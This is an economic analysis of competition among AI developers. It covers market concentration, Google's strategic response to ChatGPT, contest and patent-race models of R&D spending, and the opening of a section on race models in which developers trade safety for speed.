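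Graylin expects cheap models to take most of the market. He compares the best models to supercars in a world that runs on "buses, cars, and mopeds". The record so far is mixed. Open-weight models' share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. If their tokens cost about a tenth as much as other models', a 25 percent share brings in only about 3 percent of the revenue. Ramp's customers have adopted some Chinese models, but Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible effect on how many customers paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

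So far, cheap AI models seem to limit what a leader can charge for easy work more than they threaten its lead. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes an economic model in which customers who get little value from AI switch to open-weight models, while those who get the most stay with a closed developer's expensive ones. The developer's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between.

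### Whether a lead can feed on itself

A better AI model might help its developers invent the next one, whereas a better search engine doesn't help Google's engineers very much in inventing its successor. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would improve even faster. If he was right, a small lead in AI could grow into a very large one.

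Suppose two developers make progress along the same path, with one three months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the speed of the leader's research. The follower takes three months to reach the same point, and by then the leader is ahead by six months of progress at the old speed. If research speed doubles again, the gap grows to twelve months of progress at the old speed, even though the follower is still only three months behind on the calendar.

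The results from OpenRouter give a rough idea of what this would do to market shares. Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of how customers choose, in which a developer's sales advantage grows exponentially with its lead in capability. Using their estimate of how fast a model loses share when it stands still, the advantage is about

leader's sales ÷ follower's sales = e^(3.2 × L)

where L is the lead in years of progress at today's speed. With two developers that charge the same price, a lead of three calendar months would have these effects:

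| Speed of research | Lead, in months of today's progress | Leader's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 3 | 69% |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 83% |
| Four times as fast | 12 | 96% |

The calculation assumes that customers switch as readily as those on OpenRouter and will keep caring about extra ability as much as they do now. Both assumptions favor the leader, though someone who wants help with an email may not care that another model is a year ahead. Still, the calculation shows that AI could become as concentrated as search even if the leader's lead, measured in time, doesn't grow.

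The usual reply is that leads in AI have been short. OpenAI's early models stayed on top for about a year, and since 2024 the lead has changed hands more often and been smaller, as Demirer and colleagues show. If leading made it easier to stay ahead, leads should have been getting longer. But this evidence ends in 2025 and mostly comes from a time when people still did nearly all the research, so it's a poor guide to what happens when AI does most of it.

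A better reason to doubt that one firm will dominate is that ideas spread to competitors. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI in 2026, taking years of experience with him. Distillation also lets followers benefit from the leader's progress, although a leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for its own researchers and giving up the sales. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so doubling the number of ideas won't double the speed of progress if the chips are already busy. A shortage of chips would slow the leader down, unless it could use its higher revenue to buy more of them than anyone else.

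### Which parts of the comparison hold

Consumer assistants are the part of the AI market most like search. Most people probably won't compare several assistants every few months, and Google and Apple control what appears on their phones. If the market settles while one assistant is well ahead, its owner could keep the lead for a long time, as Google did. Business customers have so far directed their new spending to whichever developer had the best model for the job, and the best model has changed too often for any developer to dominate.

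High fixed costs will probably keep the number of leading developers small in both search and AI. Learning from users seems to have mattered less in search than people feared, and there is little sign that it has protected any AI developer from competition.

In business AI, the leader's market share was only 13 percentage points above the follower's in 2025, compared with about 84 in American search. If profits are proportional to sales, AI developers would have to earn about six and a half times as much as search companies do, or roughly $600 billion a year, for the lead to be worth as much as Google's in search. But a developer that expects AI to speed up its research won't estimate the value of leading from 2025 market shares. If it believes that a three-month lead could soon bring 96 percent of sales, it has a strong reason to hurry now, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

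## Why a profitable search company joins the race

Google had about 90 percent of the search market when AI assistants arrived, so it had little reason to want a new way of answering questions. OpenAI had no search business to protect. Yet by the end of 2026 both companies were racing to build better assistants, and Google was steering its users toward one that earns less per search. In economic theory, a monopolist has one reason to hold back from an invention and another to hurry, and which is stronger depends mostly on whether a rival is coming.

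### A monopolist's two incentives

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains the reason to hold back. An invention is worth less to a monopolist than to an inventor in a competitive industry, because part of the profit from it only replaces profit the monopolist was already making. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, explains why a monopolist has reason to hurry. In their model, a rival will use an invention to enter the market unless the monopolist gets it first. Two competing firms usually earn less between them than one monopolist would, because competition lowers prices. The monopolist therefore has more to lose from the rival's entry than the rival has to gain, which economists call the *efficiency effect*.

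To see both effects at work, imagine a search company that makes $100 billion a year. Someone could build an AI assistant that answers the same questions, at a cost of $20 billion a year. These are the two companies' yearly profits before that cost, in invented numbers:

| Who builds the assistant | Search company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 billion | $0 |
| Search company only | $110 billion | $0 |
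| Rival only | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| Both | $55 billion | $25 billion |

If the search company expects no rival, it would not release the assistant, because the assistant would cost $20 billion and bring in only an extra $10 billion. A newcomer would build the same assistant, because it would earn $50 billion and has no existing profit for the assistant to replace.

Now suppose a rival is about to build the assistant, and whoever gets a certain patent can keep the other out. The search company would make $110 billion a year with the patent and $30 billion without it, so the patent is worth $80 billion a year to it and only $50 billion to the rival. The search company would therefore outbid the rival, even though the assistant adds just $10 billion to its profit.

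No patent has kept competitors out of AI, so the last row of the table is more realistic. The rival builds its assistant whatever the search company does, since even $25 billion covers the cost. The search company can do nothing and make $30 billion, or build its own assistant and make $55 billion, which is $35 billion after costs. It builds the assistant, and its profit falls from $100 billion to $35 billion. That is still $5 billion a year more than it would have made without the assistant, although the assistant would look like a terrible investment to anyone comparing the company's accounts before and after.

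A threatened monopolist doesn't always hurry, though. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that the firm willing to spend the most is certain to get the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that their result can reverse when the length of the research is uncertain. The monopolist keeps collecting its old profit until someone succeeds, and its own research may end that profit sooner. In the example, each month without an assistant is worth over $8 billion to the search company and nothing to the rival. Reinganum found that the monopolist spends less on research than its challenger if the invention would take over most of the market.

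### The chatbots Google kept to itself

Google had most of what it needed to launch a chatbot first. Eight of its employees developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) reports that Google staff were also using an internal chatbot called Meena years before such products became popular. Google publicly described Meena in January 2020 but did not release it. Two of the researchers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to start a chatbot company, Character.AI. In 2024, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back. He left again two years later, for OpenAI.

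A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for ads than a page of links, and it was expensive to run. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Without a competitor, switching to a chatbot would have raised Google's costs and lowered its revenue. This looks like the replacement effect, in which a company has less incentive to launch a new product because it would replace one that is already profitable.

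NPR suggests a different explanation, from Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that successful companies concentrate so hard on improving their main business that they fail to see what a new technology could become. They misjudge the invention's value, whereas Arrow's monopolist understands it and decides to wait.

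According to CNBC, Google's managers explained their caution about chatbots at a staff meeting in December 2022, saying that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation far more than a small company's. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has since said that Google judged its chatbots as search tools, and that they got too many facts wrong by that standard.

These explanations overlap more than they conflict. Google's reputation for accuracy helped make search profitable, so protecting that reputation also protected the old business. Judging a chatbot only by how well it searches is the kind of mistake Christensen described, because many people turned out to want help with writing and programming. The efficiency effect fits this period badly, because it implies that Google would have released a chatbot before OpenAI did if it had understood how much it could lose. Google had at least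 two years' warning of a possible competitor, because OpenAI had been selling access to its GPT-3 model since 2020.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google had reportedly declared a "code red". In January, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products and to review them faster.

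The likely cost to Google of doing nothing rose in those weeks, while its technology and the profit it could expect from a chatbot in a market without competitors hardly changed. In the example, before the rival arrives, the search company makes $100 billion without an assistant or $90 billion with one, after costs. Once the rival arrives, it makes $30 billion without an assistant or $35 billion with one.

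On February 7, 2023, Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added to the pressure by introducing a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. It told investors that each percentage point of the search-advertising market was worth about $2 billion in revenue. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told the Financial Times that profit from search would be extra income for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of its own. The replacement effect was therefore weaker for Microsoft, which earned so little of the profit from search that it had little to lose if search became less profitable for everyone.

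Taking ten points of market share from Google would have brought in $20 billion, by Microsoft's figure. Google would probably have lost more than that, because it earns more than Bing from the same search. Bing ended up gaining very little.

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. In a promotional example, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8 percent on February 8, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. The managers who had worried about mistakes had good reason, but Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

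### More searches, less money from each

Google has since rebuilt search around AI. In 2024 it began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results. In 2025 it gave American users AI Mode, where they can ask questions and follow-ups as they would with ChatGPT, and in May 2026 it built AI Mode into its main search service. According to Battelle's *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (2026), more than a billion people started using it almost at once. Google estimates that AI Mode queries double every quarter.

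John Battelle, who has written about the search industry for decades, had doubted that Google could afford to run AI search. He now thinks he underestimated its engineers, because AI Mode runs on small, fast models that cost far less than the leading ones. AI Mode's billion users are weaker evidence of success than they appear, because most were already using Google, which put AI Mode in front of them, so they didn't have to choose it over ChatGPT.

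AI Mode earns less from advertising per query than ordinary search. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of Google searches grew at its fastest rate in five years, but search revenue rose by only 12 percent, to $63.35 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Search revenue had grown by 19 percent in the first quarter (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 17 percent in the second (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Google's managers said AI Mode's lower revenue was one reason for the slowdown (Southern, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, 2026).

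Alphabet's quarterly filing helps show where the growth went. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that people clicked on 8 percent more ads than a year earlier and that advertisers paid 4 percent more per click. Multiplying the two gives

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12

which accounts for the 12 percent. Over the first nine months of the year, the price per click also rose by 4 percent, but clicks rose by 11 percent. So the slowdown came from the number of clicks and not from their price. Clicks grew more slowly while searches grew faster, which is what one would expect if AI Mode answers people's questions without their needing to click on anything. The count does include clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app store, so it isn't a perfect measure of search.

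Some advertisers are unhappy. Landymore (2026), in *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, relays a New York Times interview with a marketer who had cut one client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500 and moved the money to other sites. But if advertisers as a whole were leaving, the auction price of a click should have been falling.

Search ads fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time because revenue from Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and AI models, doubled to $30.7 billion. Landymore also presents this drop as a bad sign, but if cloud revenue had stayed where it was a year earlier, search's share would have risen slightly, from 55 to about 57 percent.

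Whether AI Mode is costing Google money depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose Google handled 100 ordinary searches last year and earned 5 cents on each, for a total of $5. This year it handles 110, of which 20 are in AI Mode and earn half as much. Its income is

90 × $0.05 + 20 × $0.025 = $5.00

so it has answered 10 percent more questions for the same money. If those 20 people would otherwise have used ordinary search, AI Mode has cost Google 50 cents. If they would have gone to ChatGPT, Google would have earned only $4.50 without AI Mode, which has therefore brought in an extra 50 cents. Alphabet's accounts can't distinguish between these cases, since they record only what people did.

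Google is acting as if it has to worry about competitors. A monopolist without any would keep people away from a product that earned less per search, but Google is trying to earn more from AI Mode by putting ads into longer conversations (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary ones, so Google may learn more about what a person wants to buy. In the last week of October, it extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*). Several news sites wrote about a possible retreat that week, after one user found the AI Mode button missing from his browser, but he still had AI Mode on his other machines, and the first journalist to report it couldn't reproduce what he saw.

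### The fall in Alphabet's shares

On October 29, the day after Alphabet published these results, its shares fell 12.6 percent. It was their worst day since the company went public in 2004, and Alphabet lost about $482 billion in market value.

At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing $482 billion today is equivalent to losing $24 billion a year forever. That is more than a quarter of the roughly $90 billion a year that Google makes from search. If investors were reacting only to the news about search, they became much more pessimistic about Google's search business in a single day.

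Investors also had other reasons to sell. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Alphabet earned $2.12 a share when analysts had expected around $3.01. Losses on its investments in other companies accounted for 55 cents of the difference. Total revenue was also slightly below forecasts, and Alphabet repeated that its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027. Search was still a large part of the worry. Fund manager David Wagner, quoted in the article, said that in a market afraid of AI eating into Google's main business, "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating".

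In the same results, the cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, largely because other companies wanted Google's AI services and computing power. At that rate it would make over $44 billion a year, about half as much as search. So Google is using AI to defend itself, but it is also already making a lot of new profit from it. Investors may have expected the rise in cloud profit, which would explain why it didn't stop the shares from falling. But Google's managers have now seen how sharply the shares can fall when search slows, even with search revenue still growing by 12 percent.

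### How much searching ChatGPT does

OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). OpenAI counts every question that makes ChatGPT look something up on the web.

Data on website traffic suggest something different, possibly because they understate how much people use ChatGPT. Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions in one sitting makes ten queries but only one visit, and people who use the phone app are missed. Another common measure, the number of visitors a service sends to other sites, also understates ChatGPT's use because people often read the answer and stop there. OpenAI's own count may instead overstate how much ChatGPT is used for search. ChatGPT can search the web without being asked, so a request to plan a holiday could count as a search even if the user would never have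 typed it into Google.

Google's search revenue is running at about $253 billion a year. A company that handled a fifth as many searches and earned as much from each would make roughly $50 billion a year, almost four times OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

OpenAI is a long way from collecting that. It began showing ads in ChatGPT only in February 2026. Sam Altman had reportedly put off the work in December 2025, when he declared a "code red" of his own because Google's models were catching up. Battelle calls the advertising business a "decent start" but doubts that it can overtake Google's. OpenAI has far fewer advertisers than Google to bid up the price of a click. And, as with Google's AI Mode, people who get a full answer have less reason to click on anything.

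Most of Google's money comes from the minority of searches in which someone wants to buy something. If people ask ChatGPT to explain their homework but still use Google to book a hotel, Google could lose a fifth of its searches and very little of its income. Google's total searches are still growing quickly, so much of what people ask ChatGPT must add to their Google searches rather than replace them. So far, Google seems to have given up more revenue by changing its own product than it has lost to people leaving.

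### What Google stands to lose

When AI threatens a company's existing business, the value of leading includes the old profit it would otherwise lose as well as the new profit it would gain. If the leader in AI makes $90 billion a year and the follower $10 billion, as before, a newcomer gains $80 billion a year by leading. If falling behind would also cost Google half of its $90 billion search profit, leading is worth $125 billion a year to Google. Even if AI brought nobody any new profit, leading would still be worth $45 billion a year to Google.

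Google could still have a reason to join the race even if AI turns out to be less profitable than people hope. If competition drives the price of AI down to its cost, a newcomer has no profit to gain, but cheap assistants could still take Google's searches. The low price would probably make Google's position worse, since a free assistant is a more dangerous competitor than an expensive one.

But protecting search can't justify spending more than $1.8 trillion, the value of $90 billion a year forever at a 5 percent discount rate, even if Google would otherwise lose all of that income. It also gives Google little reason to build general-purpose AI. To keep its searches, Google needs an assistant that answers everyday questions about as well as ChatGPT does, and AI Mode already does this with cheap models. Google doesn't need an AI that can run a factory or discover drugs. It doesn't even need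 to be first, as long as it catches up before people settle on another assistant.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no existing monopoly to protect, so the hope of new profit must explain more of their behavior than it does of Google's. But they can make Google move faster even if those profits never come. In the example, the search company would have kept its assistant in the laboratory indefinitely if the rival had never appeared.

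## How the prize affects spending and the number of rivals

A bigger prize can raise the industry's total spending by leading each developer to spend more and by attracting more developers. Economists study both effects with *contest models*, in which rivals put in effort to raise their chance of winning a prize.

### Paying for a better chance

Gordon Tullock published the standard contest model in 1980, with lobbying in mind. In its simplest version, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, and the losers don't get their money back. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect a profit of

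V × x / (x + Y) − x

where V is the prize. For AI, V stands for the net present value of the contested prize.

A firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

If there are n identical firms, each one's rivals spend Y = (n − 1)x, and the equation becomes

x = (n − 1)V / n²

For a prize of $900 billion, this gives:

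| Firms | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $225 billion | $450 billion | $225 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $600 billion | $100 billion |
| 5 | $144 billion | $720 billion | $36 billion |
| 10 | $81 billion | $810 billion | $9 billion |

Doubling the prize doubles every dollar figure in the table. Adding rivals makes each firm spend less, but their combined spending rises toward the full value of the prize.

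The firms would all be better off if they all spent less. If three firms each cut their spending from $200 billion to $100 billion, each would still have a one-in-three chance of winning, and its expected profit would double to $200 billion. But any of them could then spend an extra $1 billion and add almost $2 billion to its expected winnings, so an agreement to spend less would be hard to keep.

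Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* (2007) that a firm's chance of winning can also represent its share of the prize. The same numbers therefore apply if developers divide a market in proportion to what they spend, rather than one winning all of it.

Spending may affect each firm's share less than this, though. Tullock's general version raises each firm's spending to a power ε before calculating the shares, and total spending is then ε(n − 1)V/n for ε up to 1. If ε is one half, so that luck and talent count for more, three firms spend $100 billion each instead of $200 billion. Steeply rising costs have a similar effect. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), rivals spend half as much of the prize if doubling their effort quadruples its cost. That could easily be true of AI research when chips are scarce.

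In each of these versions, the share of the prize that firms spend doesn't depend on how large the prize is, but in others it can. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a model with many entrants and steeply rising costs, in which doubling the prize quadruples spending. By contrast, *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total spending in a contest fought over several rounds stays below the value of the prize, with a lower ceiling for contests that can end quickly.

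### When the extra spending is a waste

Tullock's lobbyists produce nothing, and the government would give somebody the monopoly anyway, so society would be better off if nobody lobbied. Corchón concludes that someone planning for the good of society would stop many contests of this kind, but might subsidize a research contest because it produces something useful.

When two AI developers advertise rival chatbots to the same customers, much of the spending only decides which developer gets the sale. Spending on better models also benefits customers, and sooner than they would otherwise have benefited.

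In the table, going from three firms to five adds $120 billion in spending. If AI will be worth $1 trillion a year to the world, bringing it forward by about six weeks would cover that extra cost. With the $674 trillion a year that Russell imagines, an hour and a half would be enough. This ignores any danger from hurrying, but it shows that spending that is excessive for the firms can still be worthwhile for everyone else.

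### How many firms join in

Each firm's expected profit in the basic model is V/n², which falls quickly as rivals enter. Suppose a firm must spend $30 billion to hire a team and build a competitive model before it has any chance of winning. With a $900 billion prize, five firms can each expect $36 billion and will enter, but a sixth would reduce this to $25 billion, less than the cost of entry. If the prize doubles, seven firms can enter profitably.

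The number of firms therefore grows roughly with the square root of the prize, so the prize has to quadruple for the number of firms to double. Entry costs also use up most of the profit left after contest spending. Of the $900 billion prize, the five firms spend $720 billion on the contest and $150 billion on entry, which leaves $30 billion.

Less efficient firms may stay out however large the prize is. In Corchón's version with unequal costs, two firms that pay $1 for a unit of effort will keep out a third that pays $2. Raising the prize doesn't help the third firm, because the other two respond by spending more. So a bigger prize attracts firms that couldn't otherwise cover the cost of entry, but not firms that are much less efficient.

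### Patent races

Tullock's model does not include time. In the late 1970s, economists added it to study companies competing for a patent, and they soon disagreed about what happens when another rival joins.

In Loury's *Market structure and innovation* (1979), each firm spends a single sum on research at the start. The more it spends, the sooner it is likely to finish, and the first to finish gets the whole prize. Loury found that an extra rival makes each firm spend less, although the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are working on it.

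*Market structure and innovation: a reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed how the firms pay for research. Each firm pays a fixed cost to enter, then pays year by year until one of them succeeds. With this change, an extra rival makes each firm spend more.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The prize is again $900 billion. A firm that spends $100 billion would take three years on average to finish if it worked alone, and it would have to spend four times as much to halve that time. Ignoring discounting and the cost of entry, the two models give:

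| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Paying once, at the start (Loury)** | | |
| Each firm pays | $112.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Average time until someone wins | 17 months | 12 months |
| **Paying every year (Lee and Wilde)** | | |
| Each firm pays per year | $100 billion | $144 billion |
| Average time until someone wins | 18 months | 10 months |
| Each firm pays in total, on average | $150 billion | $120 billion |

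In both models, a third firm lowers the other two firms' chances of winning, which is a reason to spend less. But if the firms pay every year, a third firm also shortens the expected race, so each firm can expect to pay for less time. Spending $144 billion a year is easier to justify if it will probably last only ten months. At least in this example, each firm's average total spending falls in both models, so the two results are less opposed than they seem.

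For AI developers, a data center is mostly an up-front cost, as in Loury's model, while salaries and computing power rented by the month are running costs, as in Lee and Wilde's. A patent race ends when someone wins, but AI development has had no such end so far. If a new model loses half its market share in three months, as Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter, its developer has to keep paying for the next one. Without an end, an extra rival doesn't shorten the time developers pay running costs, so Lee and Wilde's reason for spending more no longer applies.

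More recent economic models of AI, such as Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also include a risk of catastrophe that grows as firms advance.

Loury also found that each firm spends more than would be best for society and that too many firms enter. Each firm considers how spending more improves its own chance of winning, but ignores how it lowers the others' chances. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion in 1980. In their model, firms duplicate one another's work, so an industry can spend too much on research in total even though each firm makes less progress than would be ideal. If five developers each spend $10 billion to discover the same training method, they spend $50 billion on research that one of them could have done for $10 billion. There is much less duplication if they try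 five different methods.

Loury's result assumes that the prize equals the invention's whole value to society. If AI developers keep only a few percent of that value, as the innovators Nordhaus studied did, the benefit to everyone else could easily outweigh the waste from duplicated work. The race might then bring spending closer to the level that is best for society.

### Falling behind

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) points out that in the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success. No firm can therefore pull ahead, as it could in an ordinary race.

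Once firms can pull ahead, the result depends on how much luck is involved. If the prize goes to the first firm to finish a known amount of research, even a small lead can be decisive. The follower knows it can't catch up and drops out, and the leader can then slow down. If discovery is partly luck, the follower has a reason to continue. Ulrich Doraszelski showed in 2003 that it may even spend more than the leader, which can rely on what it has already learned.

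Meta has behaved more like the follower in Doraszelski's model. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025, and that summer Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, set up a new AI laboratory and offered some researchers pay worth more than $100 million. Meta would have had little reason to spend this much if it thought the leaders were out of reach.

### A contest for general-purpose AI

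Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri applied this kind of model directly to general-purpose AI in a paper published in 2020. Theirs is an *all-pay contest*, in which every team pays whether it wins or not, and it is possible that nobody succeeds. A team's chance of success is

a × x / (b + x + Y)

where x is its own spending and Y is its rivals'. The number a is the best chance its technology could ever give it, and b measures how hard the problem is. The teams want to win rather than to make money, so each spends as much as it can without expecting a loss.

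Suppose the prize is $900 billion and b is $50 billion for both of two teams. The stronger team has an a of 50 percent and the weaker one has 40 percent. The most that a team can spend without expecting a loss, if it has no rival, is

a × V − b

which is $400 billion for the stronger team and $310 billion for the weaker. The stronger team spends its $400 billion, and the weaker team would now lose money on any amount it spent, so it stays out. With more teams, only those tied for the best combination of technology and costs take part. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of serious competitors is unlikely ever to be large.

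This result depends heavily on the stronger team spending until it has no expected profit left. If it maximized profit instead, it would spend far less, and the weaker team would enter the race. In the example, the stronger team would spend $72 billion and have a 10 percent chance of success, while the weaker team, still trying only to win, would spend $238 billion and have a 26 percent chance. A developer that cares more about winning than about profit can therefore have a better chance of success than one with better technology.

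Naudé and Dimitri were right that only a few companies would compete at the frontier, but more do than their strictest result allows. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete there in 2026, with different costs and abilities. The ranking has also changed since Naudé and Dimitri supported their conclusion by noting that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in fields such as machine learning. Anthropic, which took the largest share of business spending on language models in 2025, didn't exist when they wrote.

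They also consider a second prize, for a team that builds something valuable but falls short of general-purpose AI. If such a result is worth $180 billion and the stronger team has up to a 50 percent chance of achieving it, its spending rises from $400 billion to $490 billion. The second prize gives teams a reason to spend more because only a team that does the research can win it, whereas a follower gets some income in any case.

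This matters for AI because a developer that fails to build general-purpose AI can already earn a lot by selling a very good programming assistant. Naudé and Dimitri propose that governments use second prizes and public contracts to steer research toward safer systems, and tax the winner more heavily if its AI is dangerous. A 20 percent tax on the prize would cut the stronger team's spending from $400 billion to $310 billion. The proposed tax works only if the government can tell how dangerous the AI is and the developer can't move somewhere with lower taxes.

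### What the companies are spending

Early in 2026, the largest technology companies announced how much they planned to invest that year:

| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | about $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion |

At the midpoints of these ranges, the three companies would spend about $505 billion, over 70 percent more than the year before. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but data centers and chips account for most of the increase. Analysts' forecast of $600 billion in American AI investment in 2026 looks reasonable once Microsoft and others are added.

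Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion cover many years, and much of the money will go to companies that build data centers. Some of it will therefore pay for those companies' capital spending, so adding the commitments to that spending would count some computers twice.

The Tullock model can estimate how large a prize would justify a given level of spending. Suppose five equal firms together spend $600 billion a year for five years, purely for the chance to lead, and the contest then ends. At a discount rate of 5 percent, their spending has a present value of about $2.7 trillion. In the model, five equal firms together spend four-fifths of the prize, so the prize must be worth about $3.4 trillion, equivalent to $170 billion a year forever. At 10 percent, a more realistic rate for such a risky project, the prize would have to be worth about $310 billion a year.

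Google makes roughly $90 billion a year from search, so the developers would be competing for a prize two to three and a half times as large. That is a lot to expect, but it is only about 1 percent of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic was preparing to describe to investors. The spending can be rational even if the prize is worth far less than the quadrillions Russell estimates.

### A race or a growing market

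The companies might spend this much even without a race, because demand for their services has been strong. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and Anthropic ran short of computing power.

If the spending is ordinary investment, customers have to pay for it. To earn a 10 percent return, equipment that costs $600 billion and lasts five years must bring in about $160 billion a year after running costs. If the industry buys that much every year, it will eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use at once and need about $790 billion a year. Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, which lowers the figure somewhat.

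Customers aren't paying nearly that much yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year and Google's cloud revenue at $123 billion. Both figures are before operating costs, and Google's includes services that have nothing to do with AI. Revenue would have to grow several times over, which is possible within a few years at recent growth rates, but a company that starts building now is betting that this growth will happen.

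Anthropic's commitments look less extreme when compared with its revenue and growth. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, a third more than its current annual revenue. A company that grew by 47 percent in one quarter could reasonably expect to afford that, with or without a race. But long contracts also keep computing power from competitors, which is a good reason to sign early if leading matters.

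Executives have given both kinds of reason. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, because Google could use any extra data centers elsewhere in its business. This is close to an ordinary argument about capacity, since the company loses little by building too early.

In a September 2025 podcast interview, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. He argued that if superintelligence became possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history.

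As an invented example, suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late, while building late loses Meta $1 trillion if it comes early. Building early is the better choice if the chance of an early arrival is above one in six. If being late would lose Meta $2 trillion, the chance only has to be above one in eleven. So someone who thinks the prize is very large can justify the spending while believing it will probably be wasted.

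Both executives were defending their budgets to people who might object, so their statements aren't neutral evidence. The capital spending figures also can't show whether the firms are in a contest or an ordinary growing market. A better test would be how total spending changed if one large developer dropped out. In a contest, the others would each spend a little more but the total would fall, from $600 billion to $450 billion if three firms became two. In an ordinary growing market, the customers would move to the remaining firms, which would need to build nearly as much between them as all the firms did before.

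### The prize that people believe in

A firm decides how much to spend before anyone knows what the prize is worth. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $900 billion. If both estimate its value correctly, they spend $225 billion each. If both think it is worth $1.8 trillion, they spend $450 billion each, and their combined spending equals the whole prize. If both think it is worth $2.7 trillion, they spend $675 billion each, a total of $1.35 trillion, and together lose $450 billion.

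An optimistic firm can also earn more than a realistic one. If only one firm overestimates the prize at $1.8 trillion, it spends $400 billion while its realistic rival spends $200 billion. The optimist wins two times out of three and makes an average profit of $200 billion. The realist averages $100 billion, less than half of what it would make against another realist. An investor who looked only at results would probably conclude that the optimist had better judgment.

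An addressable market of $30 trillion can affect behavior even if developers never earn that much. If investors believe the figure, they will give developers money to spend, and a more skeptical developer may struggle to keep up. Even if competition eventually leaves developers with little profit, as Graylin expects, they could spend hundreds of billions of dollars before then.

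## How competition for the prize affects speed and safety

In the contests described so far, a developer that hurries risks only money. But a developer that releases a powerful AI system before testing it properly could also cause a catastrophe that ruins careful developers too. This is a *shared hazard*, a risk that one developer's work imposes on everyone. Researchers have built several models of races with a shared hazard, most of them in 2025 and 2026. In nearly all of these models, competition makes developers less careful. Whether a bigger prize makes this worse depends on which part of the prize grows.

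### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent, however careful the losers were.

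A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity* (e). A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and another team's success is worth 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

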